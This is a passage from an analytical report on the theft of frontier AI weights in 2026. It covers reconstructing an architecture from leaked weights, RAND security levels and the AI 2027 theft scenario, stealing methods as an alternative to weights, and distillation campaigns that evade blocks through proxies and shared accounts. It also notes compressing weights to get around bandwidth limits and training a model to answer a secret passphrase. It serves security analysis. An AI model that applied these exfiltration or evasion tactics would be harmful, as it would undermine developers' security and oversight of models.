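### Running weights without the architecture

K3's download includes a configuration file that describes the model's architecture, but a leaked model may come without one. Someone with only the weights could work out from the number and dimensions of the weight matrices that K3 has 93 layers and 896 experts. They could not work out from these that each token uses 16 experts, or which activation function the model applies (the formula that turns a unit's input into its output). K3's activation function is unusual and has two constants of its own.

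A thief can test guesses about a model's unknown settings by measuring how well it predicts the next word of ordinary text. This works well when only one setting is unknown, but when several are wrong at once, correcting one may not visibly improve the predictions. A nearly correct reconstruction could also run but reason worse than the original, and the thief might not notice.

Related public models make the search for a missing architecture much shorter. In *Kimi K3* (2026), SemiAnalysis inferred parts of K3's design from Kimi Linear, an earlier model that Moonshot had published to test the same ideas. The hardest case would be an unreleased model with several secret changes to its design. Even then, a machine that serves the model must also hold the program that runs it, so an intruder who copies the weights from that machine can probably take both. A missing architecture is more of an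 obstacle for people who receive only the weights from someone else.

### How much the barrier matters to different holders

Hobbyists face the highest barrier. No ordinary home computer can run K3 at a useful speed, and Outlook Business reports that analysts expect few users to run it on their own infrastructure because of the cost. Smaller leaked models are easier to run. Miqu, for example, took up less than 50 gigabytes. Renting also makes occasional use affordable. An hour on the B300 server costs $75 and could produce 400,000 tokens, or roughly 300,000 words, which is more than someone seeking a few dangerous answers would need.

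Criminal groups can afford more, or can charge the computing to a victim's cloud account. Thieves have run up $100,000 on one such account in a single day, which would cover eight weeks' rent on the smallest B300 server that can run K3. Large operations are harder to hide and to fund. At the speeds Umans measured, a thousand AI agents working at once would need about 250 B300 chips and cost $2,300 an hour.

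Companies can pay for the hardware, and Umans' experience suggests that a capable small team can do the engineering if public software supports the model. A company could therefore use a leaked model internally without much difficulty. Selling access would be much harder, because the company would need thousands of customers to match the developer's costs and could not advertise for them without risking a lawsuit.

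The barrier matters least to states that want a model for intelligence work or research. They can afford many servers and do not need to make a profit. A state's total chip supply becomes a serious constraint only if the state wants to run hundreds of thousands of agents or serve its whole economy.

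## Forecasts and expert judgements about stolen frontier models

No theft of a leading closed model's weights has become public, so estimates of what a state or a rival laboratory would do with stolen weights come from analysts' reasoning, a detailed scenario and polls of security specialists. Some of the premises can be checked against events in 2026, but the conclusions are still judgements.

### What a thief would want a model for

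Banerjee considers the possible motives for stealing a model and finds most of them weak, including profit from serving the model and insight into the developer's methods. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more for a sale to another government, but doubts a copy would be worth that much and assumes that only governments already racing to build advanced AI would buy one.

A state also has reasons to keep a stolen model hidden. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into any service it suspects of running a copy. A state that sold access would risk exposing the theft. Banerjee thinks the diplomatic consequences would also stop most states from posting the weights online, though activists who believe in open software might do so.

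The remaining uses are private. A thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development. The thief could also use it for AI research, so Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up such work. The hypothetical example is a future GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its research five times as fast.

The exception applies only if the model is unreleased. If a laboratory can access a model through a service, it can already use it in its own research, and the weights would mainly add privacy and freedom from the developer's limits.

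### How a stolen model could help build its successors

If a stolen model can do AI research, the thief can have it write training code, design experiments and produce training data for a new model. The snapshot argument treats the leaked copy as frozen, and the stolen file does stay the same, but the new model has weights that were not in the leak. If the new model is better at research than the stolen copy, it can take over the work and help build the next one.

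This also weakens the argument's assumption that the thief lacks the methods to build a successor, because a capable enough stolen model could rediscover some of them. The argument then depends on how much the model speeds up research, and the best public evidence on that comes from Anthropic.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, chat messages and documents from July, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was on a scale Epoch AI developed.

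By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means the AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. Since Claude investigated the tasks and rated them, a systematic error in its judgement could affect the whole index.

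Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude completed 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller because the work it leads still takes time.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The research group METR then examined the company from the inside and published its results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

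*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a speedup of about 1.7 times (2 to the power 0.8). This is far below Banerjee's factor of five, but it is a large effect for a technology that led almost none of the work in February.

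A simple calculation shows how much the size of the factor matters. Suppose the developer's methods are 12 months of work ahead of the thief's, and each side completes one month of work per month without AI. The table shows where the two sides stand six months after a theft, in months of unassisted work.

| Case | Developer's progress | Thief's progress | Developer's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
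| Fivefold speed-up, no theft | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| Fivefold speed-up, thief gets all of it | 30 | 30 | 12 |
| Fivefold speed-up, thief has few chips and gets only twofold | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| 1.7-fold speed-up, no theft | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 1.7-fold speed-up, thief gets all of it | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Stealing the model saves the thief up to 24 months of work if the speed-up is fivefold, but only about four months at today's estimated rate. The thief does not overtake the developer in these cases, because the developer has the same model. To get ahead, the thief would need to make better use of it, for instance with more chips, or the developer would need to slow down. If the developer paused its research for safety reasons, a thief with the full fivefold speed-up would close the 12-month gap in 2.4 months. Securing weights is therefore important to any plan for slowing AI development that leaves out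 some capable laboratories.

The calculation overstates what the theft adds because it leaves out the thief's existing AI models, which would already speed up its research. It also holds both speed-ups constant, although the developer would presumably build a better research model within those six months, and the thief might use its copy to do the same.

Chips may be the thief's main constraint, because research involves running many experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A state could pool several companies' chips, but that would take them away from the companies' own work.

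The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests that a short lead may matter more in AI research than in most other uses. Open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, but a model from a few months earlier may have been much less useful to researchers. Part of the rise could also have come from Anthropic's staff learning to delegate more, a skill a thief's staff would have to learn for themselves.

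### The theft in the AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed public account of such a theft is in *AI 2027*, a fictional story about the arrival of superhuman AI that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered as their best guess about the future. The main rivals in the story are a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a leading Chinese one, DeepCent. The assumptions about theft come from a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

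Dean uses RAND's five security levels, which rank a developer by the attackers it can stop. Level 3 stops major criminal groups and disgruntled employees, with budgets of up to $1 million. Level 4 stops ordinary operations by state hackers. Level 5 stops the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with perhaps a thousand people and $1 billion. In Dean's version, a developer must have a 95% chance of defeating an attempt by a level's attackers to steal its weights within two months to reach that level.

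In the forecast, OpenBrain is at about level 3 when China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's most advanced model, in early 2027. China was about six months behind before the theft, which narrows the gap. The US government learns of the theft within a month and helps OpenBrain reach level 4. Even with top-priority government support, getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year.

Dean expects the theft to intensify the race. In this forecast, the Chinese project now has advanced work to protect and fears American sabotage, so it divides its staff into closed groups and watches them closely. OpenBrain cuts the number of employees with access to recent research secrets from about 2,000 to 200, and later to about 100.

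A theft might also slow a race in some circumstances. A government that cannot tell how advanced its rival is may assume the worst and rush, and seeing the rival's model would reduce that uncertainty. Arms-control inspections reduce uncertainty in a similar way, but without giving the inspecting government any weapons. A government that steals a research model also gets a tool for catching up, which gives the rival a new reason to hurry.

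#### Whether a thief would succeed only once

In the scenario, OpenBrain's quickest defence is to close most of the high-capacity internet connections out of its data centres. Stealing its next model, Agent-3, a file of about 10 terabytes, would then take more than three months. That is hard to achieve, because moving 10 terabytes in 90 days takes only 1.3 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections can manage.

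A reviewer who commented on the scenario before publication thinks China would probably have stolen the later models too. One reason is that a thief could compress the file. If Agent-3 stores each weight in 16 bits and the thief could reduce this to 4, copying the file over the same connection would take about three weeks. The reviewer also expects a trend towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning.

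With that trend, a thief who already has Agent-2 might not need to steal all of Agent-3, because it could train its own model on enough of Agent-3's output to reproduce much of what reinforcement learning had added. The reviewer thinks the thief would have stolen these gains from Agent-3 or its successor, and probably the full weights as well, but accepts that there might be only one theft.

The scenario contains only three main models before OpenBrain's security becomes very strong in December 2027. If a thief had an independent 50% chance of stealing each one, it would steal two or more half the time and exactly one 37.5% of the time. But the chances are not independent, because a security flaw that allowed one theft may allow the next, while a theft that the developer discovers makes the next one harder. Banerjee is undecided for this reason. Attackers might get only one chance because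 developers would tighten their security afterwards, or they might get many because security is so difficult.

Repeated theft weakens the snapshot argument more than any improvement to a single stolen copy does, because the thief gets the developer's later work without having to reproduce it.

The experts Dean consulted were pessimistic about security. In an anonymous poll at AI security workshops, participants strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. They may worry about theft more than most people, but they also know more about the defences.

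Dean expected the defences of leading American companies to reach level 3 in 2026, and later reporting suggests that this forecast was close. In December, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below that level. If the two people are right, the companies can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop a government's hackers.

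#### How the authors' forecasts have changed

When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to surpass people at nearly everything, though their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the rapid advance that the scenario places in 2027 would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%.

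AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than give it up from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the forecasts had become only slightly shorter by August. They had started to use the speed-up of programmers as evidence.

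METR's assessment of Anthropic then sharply changed the view of Lifland and colleagues. In November, they calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

Those updates concern the speed of AI progress and provide little evidence about whether China will steal a model, but they affect how much a theft would matter. If research models arrive five months earlier than in the scenario and security improves no faster than Dean expected, developers will have models well worth stealing for longer before they can protect them.

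### Stealing methods instead of weights

A thief that wants to build its own models might prefer the developer's algorithmic insights to the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find the insights harder to protect. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the people who build models know the insights and write them down in code, documents and messages. The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to obtain such insights. Many involve no hacking. For example, an employee might mention a crucial idea at a party or in a conference talk.

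The most valuable ideas can also be the easiest to pass on. The attention mechanism, the central idea behind current language models, is simple enough to explain in a phone call.

Dean estimates that a month's most useful secrets might fit into 1 kilobyte, while the weights of a leading model take up about 2 terabytes. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but the figures imply two billion. Limits on how much data can leave a building, the main defence of weights in the scenario, are therefore almost useless for protecting secrets. Dean also assumes that spies or people under pressure from a foreign state make up as much as 1% of the staff with access to important secrets, which would be about 20 out of 2,000.

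Stolen insights can be applied to future models, while stolen weights provide only one model. How long this advantage lasts depends on what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call shelf life, the time until somebody else finds the same idea or a better one replaces it. They cite estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's computing would need methods about two years ahead to make up the difference. A thief who steals a few months' worth of secrets gains a much smaller lead, and still needs the staff and data to apply them.

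Someone who has a model's weights can work out parts of its architecture, but may find no recognisable trace of the training method. A model trained on its developer's internal documents could reveal more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling the use of secret insights as training data, even for developers that aim only for the second of five security levels. A developer that trains a research assistant on its own papers and code has to weigh that advice against the benefit of a more useful assistant.

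The distinction between the two assets is also less clear for a model that is good at research. Its holder can run it at once, as a finished product, but can also use it to develop new methods for later models, as they could with a stolen insight. RAND's comparison therefore works best for models that mainly do other kinds of work.

### Continuing extraction through distillation

A rival that distils a model can start again with each new release. The American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned of this in September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says the six firms had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "core—not merely a supplement"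 of the firms' development strategy.

According to the advisory, the firms keep their access by sending requests through proxy services known as transfer stations, which get around regional restrictions and make the requests hard to trace. They also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. The firms check the quality of the answers to detect whether the company has started tampering with them. The agencies recommend such tampering as one defence.

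Closing accounts one at a time does little harm to an operation that spreads its queries across thousands of them. LawAI cites Anthropic's February 2026 accusation that three Chinese laboratories held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 670 exchanges per account.

Unlike a single leak, distillation can give a company data from successive models. NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot AI used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from the much newer Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Stealing only GPT-4o's weights would have given the company nothing from the newer model.

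| | Stolen weights | Stolen insights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaves the developer | Terabytes, once | A few kilobytes, or a conversation | Answers to millions of requests |
| What the taker has at first | A working model | A method, but no model | Training data |
| What helps with later models | Whatever the copy can help to build | The method, until it goes out of date | New data from each new release |
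| What the developer can still do | Close the route for later models | Limit who learns new methods | Close accounts and alter answers |

Some details of the advisory are unreliable, though the errors don't refute its main accusation. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. Data from those two models might have gone into later versions of V3, but then the stated period would be wrong. The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

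The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the September advisory's accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. In the remarks Xinhua reported, the spokesperson did not address the alleged proxies and shared subscriptions, which the agencies say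 set these campaigns apart from ordinary distillation.

#### How much distillation contributes

Several people who work on language models doubt that distillation explains the strength of Chinese models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled answers to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the large gains in ability. In this view, Chinese laboratories could pay experts to write examples if they had to, but they distil because it is far cheaper.

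Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, points out that the best open-weight models are now also strong enough to be teachers, and may be easier to learn from because researchers can modify them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback for Chinese labs, and would hurt independent ones most because large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

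On the opposing side, Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* concludes from Chinese research papers from 2024 to 2026 that distillation has become essential to the rise of Chinese models. The researchers mainly target step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive ability to build, and some of the papers are about avoiding detection. Much of that work comes from researchers connected with the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers want these abilities and know how to extract them, but weaker evidence of how much distillation has contributed to the leading commercial models.

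Both sides could be partly right. Distilled examples may save a laboratory months of preparation and a lot of money, while reinforcement learning produces most of the final improvement. If so, a laboratory without the examples would reach the same level later and at higher cost, as Interconnected expects.

Stolen weights would make it more effective to train a student model on a teacher model's outputs, which is called distillation. In distillation's original form, the student learns from the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contains far more information than the one token the teacher chooses. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that commercial services don't reveal enough for this. Someone with the weights can calculate all the probabilities, read any reasoning that the service hides, and run as many queries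 as their chips allow. A state could use one stolen model this way to train several smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

Who is right about distillation also affects how attractive theft would be. If the agencies are right, successful blocking should make open-weight models fall further behind, so a stolen copy of a closed model would stay valuable for longer. If the doubters are right, the gap should widen only briefly. The gap was still about three months in early December 2026, but that may not yet show the effect of blocking, because Moonshot could have collected the data for its newest model long before the advisory came out.
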